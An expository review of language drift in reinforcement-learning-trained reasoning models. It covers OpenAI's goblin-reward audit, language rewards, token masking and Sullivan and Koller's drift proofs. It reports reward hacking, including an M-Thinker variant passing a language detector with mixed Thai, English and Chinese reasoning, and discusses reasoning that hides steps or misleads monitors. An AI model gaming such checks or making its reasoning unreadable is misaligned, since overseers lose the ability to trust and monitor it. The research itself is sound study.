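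This doesn't mean that Astra hides its reasoning in a code. OpenAI found no sign that it could conceal the steps of a difficult problem in unrelated text. It could leave out its reasoning only on tasks it could do without writing the steps down. But in those tests OpenAI instructed Astra to hide its reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about words whose meanings drift without such instructions.

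### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains in some detail how the company's models came to fill their metaphors with two English words, "goblin" and "gremlin". After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

The first clue was that ChatGPT mentioned goblins mostly when users had given it the "Nerdy" personality, which came with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblins were about 78 times as common per response with this personality as without it.

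OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

This evidence is convincing because OpenAI compared scores within each task. If it had compared average scores across all tasks, goblins might have seemed to raise scores only because they appeared in tasks that earned high scores anyway. Li and colleagues' comparison of mixed and single-language answers may have had this weakness.

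Even so, the audit doesn't prove that the word itself raised the reward. Outputs with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Rescoring the same text with "goblin" replaced by a plainer word would separate the two effects, but OpenAI doesn't report having done this. The distinction matters little for the spread of the habit, because training reinforces every token in a high-scoring output.

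Mentions of goblins also increased in conversations without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to conversations with them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both kinds of conversation. For example, if they doubled from 1% to 2% with the instructions, they might double from 0.01% to 0.02% without them.

OpenAI thinks later training made this worse, because the company used some of the model's own outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

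OpenAI removed the reward and filtered references to the creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5's training had already started. So for Codex, its programming tool, the company told the model not to mention the creatures. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

### What a similar audit of foreign words would need

An audit of GPT-5.3-Codex could begin the same way, by comparing the rewards of rollouts for the same prompt with and without foreign words in the reasoning. The rollouts should be of similar length, since the model may write more when it is struggling.

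The comparison would work best on rollouts from early in training, before the words became common. If foreign tokens occurred independently, about 55% of 5,000-token chains would contain at least one at GPT-5's rate, leaving plenty of chains with and without them to compare. At GPT-5.3-Codex's rate, nearly every chain would contain one.

The next step would have to differ from the goblin audit, where the Nerdy reward responded to the style of the text and changing a word could change the score. A reward for code that passes its tests is computed from the code alone, so translating a Chinese word in the reasoning of a finished rollout would not change the score. The word can affect this reward only through what the model writes afterwards. To measure this effect, researchers would need to stop the model at the foreign word, let it continue many times from there and many times from an English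 translation, and compare how often the code passes. Li and colleagues did something similar with QwQ-32B-Preview, but with only one continuation of each kind.

If the foreign word made no difference, the next possible cause to check would be the fine-tuning data. GPT-5.3-Codex could have learned to use foreign words from an earlier model's chains of thought, as DeepSeek's distilled models apparently did. But its rate is more than 30 times that of GPT-5 or the GPT-5.2 version, so copying either model could hardly explain it unless OpenAI selected examples with far more foreign text than usual. Counting foreign words in the data and at regular points during training would show when the rate began to rise.

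To establish the cause, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without the suspected reward or data and keep everything else the same. It doesn't report such a run even for the goblins, where the circumstantial evidence is much stronger.

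## Penalties for switching language, and how models get around them

Developers can try to keep a model to the user's language by rewarding outputs in that language, by changing the examples the model is trained on before reinforcement learning, or by blocking foreign tokens during decoding, which leaves the model itself unchanged. A language reward needs a program that checks which language the output is in. In a case reported in July 2026, a model learned to pass this kind of check with Thai text full of English and Chinese.

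### Ten points below the worst answer

*Nemotron-Cascade* describes a severe penalty that Nvidia used while training its models on human preferences. The reward model scored only the final answer, so the language of the reasoning had no effect on the score. For prompts written entirely in English, Nvidia's researchers gave any response with non-English tokens in its reasoning or answer a score 10 points below the lowest in the batch. They defined the penalty relative to the batch because the reward model's scores have no upper or lower limit.

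Suppose seven of the eight rollouts for a prompt are in English and score 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, and the lowest score in the batch is −5. The eighth rollout contains a Chinese word, so it gets −15. GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of −2.61 and gives all seven English ones positive advantages, including the one that scored 1.

Subtracting 100 instead of 10 would hardly change the penalty's effect, because a single outlier in a group of eight can't have an advantage below −√7, or about −2.65.

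The penalty also weakens the training signal for answer quality. If the mixed rollout had scored an average 2.5, the advantages of the best and worst English answers would differ by 3.2. With the penalty, they differ by 0.5, because the penalized score inflates the standard deviation. If all eight rollouts mix languages, the penalty has no effect.

Taken literally, the rule would also penalise correct answers to some prompts. "Translate 'fox' into Chinese" is written entirely in English, but a correct answer has to contain Chinese.

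### A bonus of 0.1

Mistral took a gentler approach in *Magistral* (2025), the report on its first reasoning models. Early training runs without language constraints often produced coherent text that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. It removed formulas and code from each response and ran a fastText classifier separately on the problem, the reasoning and the answer. If the classifier assigned all three the same language, the response received an extra 0.1 in reward.

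A response in the required format earned 0.1, and a correct answer added 0.9. Staying in the user's language therefore raised the average reward only if it lowered accuracy by less than about 11 percentage points (0.1 / 0.9). Before training, Llama-3.2 was about 26 points less accurate in Ukrainian than in English, so the 0.1 bonus would probably not have kept it in Ukrainian.

Magistral Medium's gaps were smaller. It solved 73.6% of the 2024 AIME problems in English and between 63.7% (Chinese) and 69.3% (Spanish) in the other six languages. Mistral suggests that the constraint on the reasoning language may have lowered these scores, but adds that the starting model had a roughly similar gap. A second run without the bonus would have shown how much the constraint lowered the scores.

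Mistral also changed how GRPO scales rewards. It subtracted each group's mean but divided by a standard deviation calculated over many groups, so a small bonus has only a small effect. Under ordinary GRPO, if all eight rollouts in a group are correct but one misses the language bonus, that one gets an advantage of −2.65, whereas a wrong answer in a half-correct group gets only −1. With Mistral's scaling, the language slip is penalized about a fifth as much as the wrong answer.

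### One stray token in 2,000

Suppose a correct English rollout of 2,000 tokens contains one Chinese token, and the other seven rollouts for the prompt contain none. The table compares three language rewards, each worth at most 1 and added to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The advantages are calculated as in standard GRPO.

| Language reward | Reward for the mixed rollout | Its advantage if four of eight are correct | Its advantage if all eight are correct |
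|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens in English, as in DeepSeek-R1 | 0.9995 | +0.999 | −2.65 |
| 1 if a classifier labels the whole response English | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 only if there is no foreign token | 0 | −0.77 | −2.65 |

The proportional reward has almost no effect when the rollouts differ in correctness. When they are all correct, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies the difference of 0.0005 until it has the same effect as the strictest rule (ignoring a small constant that software usually adds to the divisor). A classifier that labels the whole response will almost certainly miss the token.

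The strict rule gives a correct 2,000-token answer with one stray foreign-language token the same advantage as a wrong answer, so training discourages the other 1,999 tokens too.

Strict rules work best when foreign tokens are already rare. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of being foreign, then in about 31% of groups all eight rollouts contain at least one foreign token, and the rule makes no difference in those groups.

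Some recipes still use all-or-nothing penalties. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses a script check that gives 0 to any mixed text. Without this check, mixed text might score highly on the main reward, which uses a multilingual model to compare meanings. In *R3S* (2026), a correct answer earns nothing unless a detector identifies both the reasoning and the answer as being in the target language. A wrong answer earns 0.1 if it passes the language, format and repetition checks.

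### The Thai answer that passed the language check

*Think Natively* (2025) introduced M-Thinker, a model trained with rewards for correctness and format, plus two for its reasoning. The first was all-or-nothing and depended on whether a detector identified the reasoning as being in the user's language. The second depended on how closely a stronger model judged the reasoning to match an English solution to the same problem. By the paper's own measure of language consistency, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 99.2% in its five training languages after one round of training, and 0% without the first reward.

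*AdaMame* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) reports a very different result for M-Thinker on grade-school problems in several of the model's training languages. Its score combines a line-by-line language check with a search for English words. M-Thinker scored 0.3% after its first round of training and 0.1% after its second, compared with 51.9% for the model it started from. The combined score is close to zero if nearly every response fails either check, so it shows that nearly every response contained foreign text, but not how much.

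*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* gives an example of mixed-language text that a language detector missed. The researchers trained their own version of M-Thinker and asked it, in Thai, for the probability that the reciprocal of a random odd number below 2,010 is a terminating decimal. The model answered correctly. Its reasoning began in Thai but came to include many English terms, such as "reciprocal" and "decimal expansion", Chinese words such as 必须 ("must"), and a little Korean. The detector, langdetect, still labelled the response Thai with a confidence of 0.9999995.

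The detector's score is its confidence that Thai is the best single label for the text, not the share of the text in Thai. Because Thai script is strong evidence for Thai, a text with plenty of it can contain many foreign words and still fit Thai better than any other language.

The researchers found that a detector-based reward was largely effective without the judge. They conclude that combining the two caused the problem, because English and Chinese phrases helped the reasoning match the English solution while enough Thai remained to satisfy the detector. Their results mostly fit this explanation. M-Thinker solved more problems than a model trained without the judge but wrote fewer lines in the user's language, except in Korean with the smaller of the two models they trained.

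### Raising the requirement step by step

To fix this, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on English solutions in which they had translated 30% of the lines. During reinforcement learning, they ran the detector on each line of a response. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, or 1.1 if the share of its lines in the target language met a threshold. The threshold started at 10%. Every 40 steps, the researchers raised it by ten percentage points, up to a maximum of 95%, if at least 90% of the correct, well-formed responses met it. Reaching the maximum took at least 360 of the 600 training steps.

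The table gives averages for French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai on MMATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. A response counts as "both" if it is correct and at least 90% of its lines are in the user's language.

| Training | 4B: correct (%) | 4B: lines in language (%) | 4B: both (%) | 8B: correct (%) | 8B: lines in language (%) | 8B: both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 20.6 | 82.9 | 6.9 | 25.0 | 88.9 | 16.6 |
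| Correctness reward | 32.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| With whole-response language reward | 26.8 | 93.3 | 20.2 | 31.8 | 98.2 | 30.2 |
| M-Thinker | 35.2 | 86.4 | 23.4 | 38.8 | 93.6 | 34.0 |
| Rising threshold | 33.0 | 97.5 | 32.3 | 38.3 | 97.6 | 37.1 |

The whole-response reward lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points compared with rewarding correctness alone. The rising threshold barely lowered it for the smaller model and lowered it by less than two points for the larger one.

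Part of this advantage may come from the fine-tuning, since the other models started from different examples. The best evidence that the gradual schedule itself helps is a test in which the researchers replaced the threshold with a proportional bonus. The model then moved to the target language faster, but its accuracy was lower at every step than with the threshold, and only slightly better than with the whole-response reward.

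M-Thinker scores much better when the standard for language consistency is lenient. When the researchers required only 80% of lines to be in the right language, 38.2% of its responses were both correct and consistent, compared with 37.9% for the new method. When they required 95%, M-Thinker fell to 22.9% and the new method to 34.3%.

A line-by-line detector creates a new loophole, because a model could put its English reasoning into one very long line. In French, the longest lines did grow, from an average of 184 tokens with the whole-response reward to 223 with the rising threshold. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 check these lines, and it found mixed languages in only 0.7 to 1.6% of them, so large-scale use of this loophole is unlikely. Both the reward and the check could still have missed isolated foreign words in ordinary lines.

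### Teaching the language with 817 examples

In *Budget Alignment*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2025) mainly changed the model's starting point for reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, which tends to reason in English or Chinese, on 817 multilingual reasoning chains. They then ran GRPO on translated MATH500 problems, with a reward of 1 for correctness, 0.2 for reasoning in the right language and 0.2 for the format.

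Fine-tuning alone raised language consistency to 99 or 100% in French and Spanish and to roughly 90% in Japanese. A response counted as consistent only if a script-aware check found that the entire reasoning and the final answer were in the requested language. The table shows how often at least one of ten answers was correct.

| Test | Language | Original model (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After GRPO (%) |
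|---|---|---|---|---|
| College mathematics | French | 76.0 | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| College mathematics | Spanish | 80.5 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| College mathematics | Japanese | 68.1 | 88.0 | 91.5 |
| Graduate-level science | Spanish | 68.7 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Japanese | 22.6 | 28.5 | 34.4 |

Allowing ten attempts per question makes the first four rows hard to interpret. The college mathematics and science tests normally offer four options per question, so random guessing would find the right one within ten attempts 94% of the time. The AIME result is more convincing because AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999. In Japanese, the single-attempt success rate on the AIME rose from 4.4% to 17.9%.

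Accuracy fell on the Spanish AIME problems. The original model had done well on them by always reasoning in English, and the training made it reason in Spanish.

The losses in medicine were larger. After GRPO on mathematics, the ten-attempt score on medical questions was 46.6% in French, 76.6% in Spanish and 58.3% in Japanese. Chen and colleagues compare these with earlier scores of 70.1%, 86.6% and 75.9%, but it isn't clear that the earlier scores all come from the same model. Averaging the parameters of the original model and three fine-tuned ones brought the French score to about 76% and the Japanese score to about 70%.

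Good examples may keep a model in the user's language once reinforcement learning begins, though this is less certain. Ki and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 30,000 reasoning chains in five languages other than English, which raised its combined language score on grade-school problems from 23.4% to 88.6%. After GRPO with a reward for correctness alone, the score was 89.6%. A reward that also favored the user's language added only 0.3 points. It made a correct answer in that language worth 1.2 at the start of training and 3 at the end, compared with 1 for a correct answer in another language.

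In the progressive code-switching experiments, by contrast, the fine-tuned models wrote 83 to 89% of their lines in the user's language, and training on correctness alone cut that share to 1 to 7%. Those models had seen 500,000 English examples and 50,000 in other languages. Ki and colleagues' examples contained no English reasoning, so GRPO would have had fewer English rollouts to reinforce. Their run was also much shorter, at about 100 batches compared with 600 training steps in the code-switching experiments.

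### Blocking a script during decoding

Masking works on any model whose logits the operator can change. Before each token is drawn, the decoder sets the logits of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them zero probability and scales up the rest. Silva (2026), in *Force Qwen not to use Chinese*, did this with Qwen3-0.6B. A short program found 26,071 tokens containing Chinese characters, or 17.2% of the vocabulary.

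Silva also blocked 1,457 tokens that contain only part of a character. Computers store most Chinese characters as three bytes, and a model can assemble a rare one from tokens for individual bytes. Without this second block, some Chinese could still get through. But emoji and letters from less common scripts may need the same tokens, so the block can also damage non-Chinese text.

The mask also blocks Chinese that the user wants. When Silva asked the masked model to translate "I love China" into Chinese, it replied "I love China" and gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. A masked model also can't quote a Chinese sentence or write a person's name in the original characters. It can't write ordinary Japanese either, because Japanese uses many of the same characters.

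Silva's program looks only for Chinese characters, so a model can still write in Korean or the Japanese syllabic scripts. Masking tokens by script also cannot stop a model from using French words in English text or spelling Chinese in Latin letters.

Masking foreign-language tokens doesn't change the model's underlying probabilities. Suppose training has raised a Chinese token to 60% at some position, where the best English token has 10%. With the mask, the English token rises to 25% and greedy decoding selects it. A count of foreign tokens in the output would find none, although the Chinese token is still six times as likely as the English one before masking. Without the mask, greedy decoding would select the Chinese token again.

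### What the remedies cost and what nobody counted

| Remedy | Known cost | Not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score minus 10 | Weaker learning about quality in groups with a mixed rollout (by calculation) | Effect on the rate of mixing |
| Bonus of 0.1 for matching languages | At most part of a 4 to 10 point gap on the AIME | Stray words within the reasoning |
| Rising threshold for lines | 0 to 2 points on MMATH | Stray words within a line |
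| 817 examples, then GRPO | Losses in medicine and on the Spanish AIME | Amount of foreign text in inconsistent responses |
| Masking a script | 5.6 points on MATH500 for QwQ-32B-Preview, about one point for models that rarely switched | Probability of the blocked tokens |

The performance losses are not directly comparable, because the models, languages and problems differ. Among the rewards, the rising threshold seems to reduce performance least. The loss was much smaller than with the rewards that kept Llama in Ukrainian, or with less random sampling during that training, but the threshold has not been tried on Ukrainian. Masking needs no training, which makes it attractive for a product that only writes English, but it is a poor choice for a translator.

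The gaps in the last column would be fairly easy to fill. M-Thinker's 99% came from the same kind of check that was used in its training, so researchers should reserve a second detector for testing and keep it out of the reward. For languages with different scripts, the detector could simply count foreign characters per 1,000 tokens. An operator who masks a script can also record how much probability the mask removes at each step. If the total rises from one version of the model to the next, the model is drifting, even though users never see a foreign word.

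## A proof that reward alone does not limit drift

Most of the remedies for foreign words either lower accuracy or miss some of the foreign text. In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller argued that some loss is unavoidable. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, they prove that any limit on language drift also limits how much reward a model can get. The proof is valid, but its definition of drift is so broad that a model drifts whenever it makes fewer mistakes than people do. An experiment in the paper gives modest support to the more useful idea that drift is greater when a model has to learn something new.

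### How the proof defines drift

Let x be a question, z the reasoning and y the answer. P(z, y | x) is the probability of that reasoning and answer in human language, and π(z, y | x) is their probability under the model. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as

LD(π) = average over x of Σ P(z, y | x) × ln (P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x))

where the sum runs over every possible pair of reasoning and answer. This is the KL divergence that pre-training minimises, with human language in place of the corpus, so it is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that people write. Nobody knows P, so the definition is useful for proofs but can't be applied directly to a real model.

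The measure depends on what a model stops writing and hardly at all on what it writes instead. Suppose people would use a certain Thai word at some point in a text one time in a million, and training raises the model's probability for it to 10% and scales all other probabilities down proportionally. The divergence at that point is 0.105, and it would still be 0.105 if people used the word one time in a trillion.

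The KL penalty used in training is measured in the opposite direction, from the policy to the reference model. Before multiplying by β, it would be 1.06 for a word with a probability of one in a million under the reference model and 2.44 for a word with a probability of one in a trillion. The penalty is therefore more sensitive to stray foreign tokens than the divergence from the reference model to the policy.

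### What the theorems say

For RLVR, Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has no upper limit:

sup LD(π) = ∞

The supremum is over all models that RLVR could produce from a given starting point. In the proof, any sequence of models counts as an RLVR run if the expected reward never falls. The proof constructs one such sequence by pairing the right answer to each question with the reasoning that people would be least likely to write, then mixing this behaviour into the original model in growing proportions. The reward never falls because the added answers are right, but the probability of all other reasoning shrinks towards zero and the divergence grows without limit.

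The proof shows that a reward for answers doesn't rule out extreme drift, but not that GRPO would ever produce it. Sullivan and Koller state that RLVR allows drift but doesn't by itself cause it. The reasoning in the proof doesn't have to be strange. A model that gave the same ordinary textbook solution every time would also have unlimited drift, because it would have stopped writing the other solutions that people write.

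For supervised fine-tuning, they prove that a finite limit γ exists:

sup LD(π) ≤ γ < ∞

Here the training loss covers the reasoning as well as the answer. If the loss never rises, the model can't drift arbitrarily far from the example texts, or from human language if those texts resemble it.

The guarantee assumes that the source of the examples gives every possible text a nonzero probability, which is never true of an actual file of several thousand solutions. The limit can also be very large. If some text is a million times rarer in the examples than in human language, γ is at least about a million. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a particular fine-tuning run may drift further than a particular RLVR run on the same task.

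The remaining theorem concerns the trade-off between drift and reward. Let R(π) be the model's expected reward. For every limit ε on drift, there is a higher but still finite limit δ such that

max R(π) with LD(π) ≤ δ is greater than max R(π) with LD(π) ≤ ε

The proof starts with a model that always gives the right answer. People sometimes give wrong answers, so this model assigns zero probability to something that people write, and its drift is infinite. The proof then mixes a little of this model into the best model that stays within the drift limit ε. The mixture earns more reward than the best model within the limit, so its drift must exceed ε.

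### When being right counts as drift

The weakness of the trade-off theorem is that its measure covers the answer as well as the reasoning. Suppose that the model's reasoning has exactly the same distribution as human reasoning, and only the final answers differ. If people give the right answer with probability h and the model gives it with probability m, whatever the reasoning, the divergence is

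h × ln (h / m) + (1 − h) × ln ((1 − h) / (1 − m))

| How often the model is right | Divergence if people are right 90% of the time | Divergence if people are right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 1.76 |
| 99% | 0.14 | 3.82 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 | 5.89 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 | 12.11 |

If people are right 90% of the time, raising the model's accuracy from 99.9% to 99.9999% nearly triples its drift without changing a word of its reasoning. The extra reward is less than 0.001. A developer who limited drift to 1 here would have to accept fewer than two wrong answers in a million. The theorem is correct that limiting drift reduces reward, but the reduction can be too small for anyone to notice.

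The result no longer holds if we measure drift in the reasoning alone. A model that reasoned exactly as people do and then always gave the right answer would have zero drift and the highest possible reward. The theorem allows such a model because it places no restrictions on what a model can compute. A real network does depend on its reasoning to find the answer, and restricting the reasoning may well reduce accuracy, but experiments have to establish this.

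Sullivan and Koller anticipate the objection and reply that if the reasoning stays the same while the answers change, the meaning of the reasoning must have shifted. This is fair when people's wrong answers follow from flawed reasoning. Suppose a solution says that 3 + 4 = 8 and people go on to answer 8. A model that writes the same line and then answers 7 isn't using its reasoning in the ordinary way, and the reasoning would mislead anyone monitoring it.

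The reply is less convincing when the reasoning is sound and the mistake comes afterwards. If a solution correctly arrives at 7 and a person then writes 1 by mistake, a model that always writes 7 stays closer to the meaning of the solution than the person does.

It also doesn't help with a model that just writes fewer flawed solutions. Suppose 10% of human solutions contain a mistake that leads to a wrong answer, and 0.1% of the model's do, with everything else in the same proportions. The divergence is again 0.37. Every word has kept its meaning and every answer follows from the reasoning before it. This change counts as drift under the definition, even though developers want training to produce it.

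The theorem therefore doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion that developers must accept more and more drift, and reasoning that is harder to monitor, to keep improving models through RLVR. Sullivan and Koller concede that they haven't shown how steeply reward falls as the limit on drift tightens, and that some tasks may need very little drift.

The measured loss in performance from language rewards varies widely, from no clear loss in DeepSeek's mathematics test to 7 to 9 points for Llama in Ukrainian. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* cites another small model that recovered its language consistency with such a reward without losing accuracy. Reasoning can even become easier to monitor during RLVR. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that the chain of thought can come to reflect a model's internal computation more faithfully and informatively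 early in training, but that this depends strongly on the training data, including its diversity.

### Why reinforcement learning often stays close to the original model

Reward may allow unlimited drift, but several studies have found that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on the same prompts, using a success reward and no KL penalty for GRPO. GRPO left unrelated skills such as general knowledge and programming almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new task, but only by losing a good deal of the model's ability in these other skills.

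How much a model forgot depended mainly on its KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. To study this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a tiny network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so there were many equally good solutions. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in the language models.

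A model seems to stay close to its original version because it learns from its own outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues got results resembling GRPO when they rewarded the model's correct outputs and ignored its wrong ones, but results resembling ordinary fine-tuning when they trained it on both good and bad outputs from people or other models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) independently reached the same conclusion and found that fine-tuning also causes much less forgetting if its examples come from a recent version of the model.

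Suppose the original model solves a problem with probability p. Of the models that always solve it, the one closest to the original drops the wrong outputs and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. Its divergence from the original, measured in the direction of the KL penalty, is −ln p, which is 0.69 if p is one half and 4.6 if p is 1%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training converges to this closest solution.

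In Sullivan and Koller's direction, however, the same solution is infinitely far from the original model, because it gives zero probability to the wrong outputs. The same model can be the nearest possible solution in one proof and an example of unlimited drift in the other without contradiction, because the proofs measure distance in opposite directions. The experiments are harder to dismiss on those grounds, because the best predictor of forgetting was the divergence from the original model to the trained one, which is the direction used to define drift.

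The proof of closeness also assumes that training can reach any mixture of the available solutions, which isn't true of a real network. The Ukrainian run shows how much this matters. Suppose 1% of Llama's rollouts were in English at the start, with success rates of 80% in English and 54% in Ukrainian. If training only dropped the wrong outputs, about 1.5% of the remaining ones would be in English. In the actual run, 96.8% of the words ended up in English. Solving every problem in Ukrainian would have changed the model's language least, but training had no easy way to achieve that, while switching to English was easy.

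Other comparisons mostly agree that RLVR has narrower effects than fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed Qwen2.5-32B's predictions at many more positions than RLVR did, and that these changes were spread throughout the response. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that distilled R1 models lost almost none of their ability to follow instructions during further reinforcement learning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly. It also suggests that divergence between outputs doesn't fully predict what a model forgets.

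These findings don't rule out strange language, because the studies mostly tested whether models kept their old skills. A model could still pass a general-knowledge test after its mathematical reasoning had filled up with Chinese words. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know whether their results hold for the largest models.

### Does drift come with new abilities?

Sullivan and Koller try to reconcile closeness with the odd language of some reasoning models. If the original model can already solve a task some of the time, RLVR only has to make the successful behaviour more common. They call this behaviour sharpening and expect it to leave the language mostly alone. If the task is new to the model, RLVR has to find new behaviour. Nothing in the reward keeps its language ordinary, so they expect drift as a side effect.

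Researchers disagree about how often RLVR produces new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with RLVR did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had many. On one science and mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9% with 128 attempts. The base models could evidently write the successful solutions before RLVR, but not reliably. Sullivan and Koller cite other work in which longer training did produce new abilities.

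To test their idea, they trained three base models on GSM8K word problems, using both RLVR and supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. They ran each combination of model and method with five random seeds. They chose weak models so that school arithmetic could stand in for a hard, unfamiliar task.

They measured legibility in four steps:

1. The trained model solved a problem by greedy decoding.
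2. The researchers cut its reasoning off at ten points, from the very beginning to nine tenths of the way through.
3. Three other small chat models read each fragment, without seeing the question, and guessed the final answer.
4. A fragment counted as legible if the guess matched the model's own answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

The table shows the difference in legibility between the two kinds of training, measured as the area between their curves. A negative number means the RLVR model's reasoning was less legible. The last column compares versions of the models with similar accuracy.

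| Model | Accuracy before training: first answer / last answer | After RLVR | After fine-tuning | Legibility difference | At similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% / 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2% / 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% / 20% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The first two accuracy figures are separate because the base models didn't stop after answering. They went on to invent and answer more questions, while the reward depended only on the last answer. Qwen could therefore raise its score from 20% to about 61% just by learning to stop after its first answer, which Sullivan and Koller class as sharpening. Llama and Gemma had few correct first answers, so Sullivan and Koller class most of those models' improvement as new behaviour. As they predicted, only Llama and Gemma became less legible under RLVR than under fine-tuning.

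Replacing the models' reasoning with reasoning of similar length from a different question made the original answer less likely for all three, which is evidence that they were using their own reasoning.

The results fit the hypothesis, but they cover only three models, and it isn't clear that Llama and Gemma learned anything new in the relevant sense. If Llama's chance of solving each problem were 8% before training (the first and last answers combined), it would solve about 74% of them at least once in 16 attempts. Its rise to 23% in one attempt could therefore also be sharpening. Excluding the gain from learning to stop, Qwen improved by 18 percentage points, more than Llama's 15 or Gemma's 9. Giving the base models many attempts, as Yue and colleagues did, would show which of the later solutions were new.

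The size of the effect is also hard to judge because it depends on how the area is scaled. If the whole length of the reasoning counts as 1, Llama's −0.24 means that readers guessed correctly about 27 percentage points less often on average. But on that scale, another area reported in the paper, 0.56, would require an average difference of 62 points, which is implausible because readers can rarely guess anything from the first half. If each tenth of the reasoning counts as 1, Llama's average difference is only about 2.7 points.

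Sullivan and Koller compared RLVR with fine-tuning, not with the models before training, so the difference could have arisen because fine-tuning on clear written solutions made the reasoning easier to follow. This would also explain how fine-tuning can move a model further from its starting point, as Shenfeld and colleagues found, and still leave it more legible.

The printed examples show what the lower scores mean. Llama's reasoning after RLVR was repetitive but readable. In one Gemma example, Lily has made 50 friends and Amy has made 20 more than Lily. The model correctly gave Amy 70 friends, then wrote that "Lily's total friends is 50 + 50 = 100", added 20 and got the right total of 120. The arithmetic works if the 100 stands for 50 friends each, but the sentence gives all 100 to Lily. This is a small drift in meaning within English, and none of the printed examples contains a foreign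 word.

Foreign words would have been unlikely in any case, because the researchers considered only training temperatures of 0.3 and 0.5, at which the models would almost never sample a rare token, and limited each response to 256 tokens.

Llama drifted more than Gemma. Sullivan and Koller attribute this to Gemma's lower success rate, since a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every rollout fails. With a 1% chance of success on every problem, all the rollouts would fail in about 53% of groups of 64. At Llama's 2%, they would all fail in about 27% of groups. Drift may therefore be greatest on tasks that a model finds hard but sometimes solves.

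Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a way round this obstacle. Ordinary RLVR lowered the share of problems their models could solve within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. When they first fine-tuned the models on a few of a teacher model's solutions to problems at the edge of the models' ability, and then applied RLVR, the share rose by 9.8 points over the base models. This matters for Sullivan and Koller's argument because the new behaviour came partly from examples, whose language a developer can choose. Cai and colleagues didn't measure drift, so their results don't show whether readable examples would keep the later reasoning readable.

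In a further test, RLVR models of the same type read one another's reasoning. Llama and Gemma models from different RLVR runs understood each other less well than those from different fine-tuning runs, but Qwen models showed the reverse. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run of Llama and Gemma drifted in its own direction, and that a model of the same type from another run might therefore be a poor monitor. But the fine-tuned models had all been trained to imitate the same solutions, so we would expect their styles to be similar even if the RLVR models had hardly drifted.

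The researchers list several limitations of their work. They had the resources only for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and found only one suitable dataset. The drift they saw was far milder than in some of the most advanced models. Their reader models have probably drifted from human language too, though presumably not all in the same direction. The researchers have not yet tested the trade-off between drift and reward in an experiment.

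### Is mixing languages drift at all?

Sullivan and Koller doubt that language mixing should count as drift, because bilingual people mix languages all the time. Their definition gives this view some support. If human language includes sentences that begin in Spanish and end in English, a model that wrote such sentences as often as people do would not be drifting, while one that never wrote them would be.

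The definition depends on how often people would switch languages in response to the same question. Suppose people would switch to Chinese at a certain point 1% of the time. A model that switches there half the time has a divergence of 0.64 at that point, even if every switch is grammatical and easy for a bilingual reader to follow. The fact that bilingual people mix languages therefore justifies some mixing by a model, but not an unlimited amount. It does not justify a word like 护身 in the middle of an arithmetic problem, because no bilingual person would put it there.

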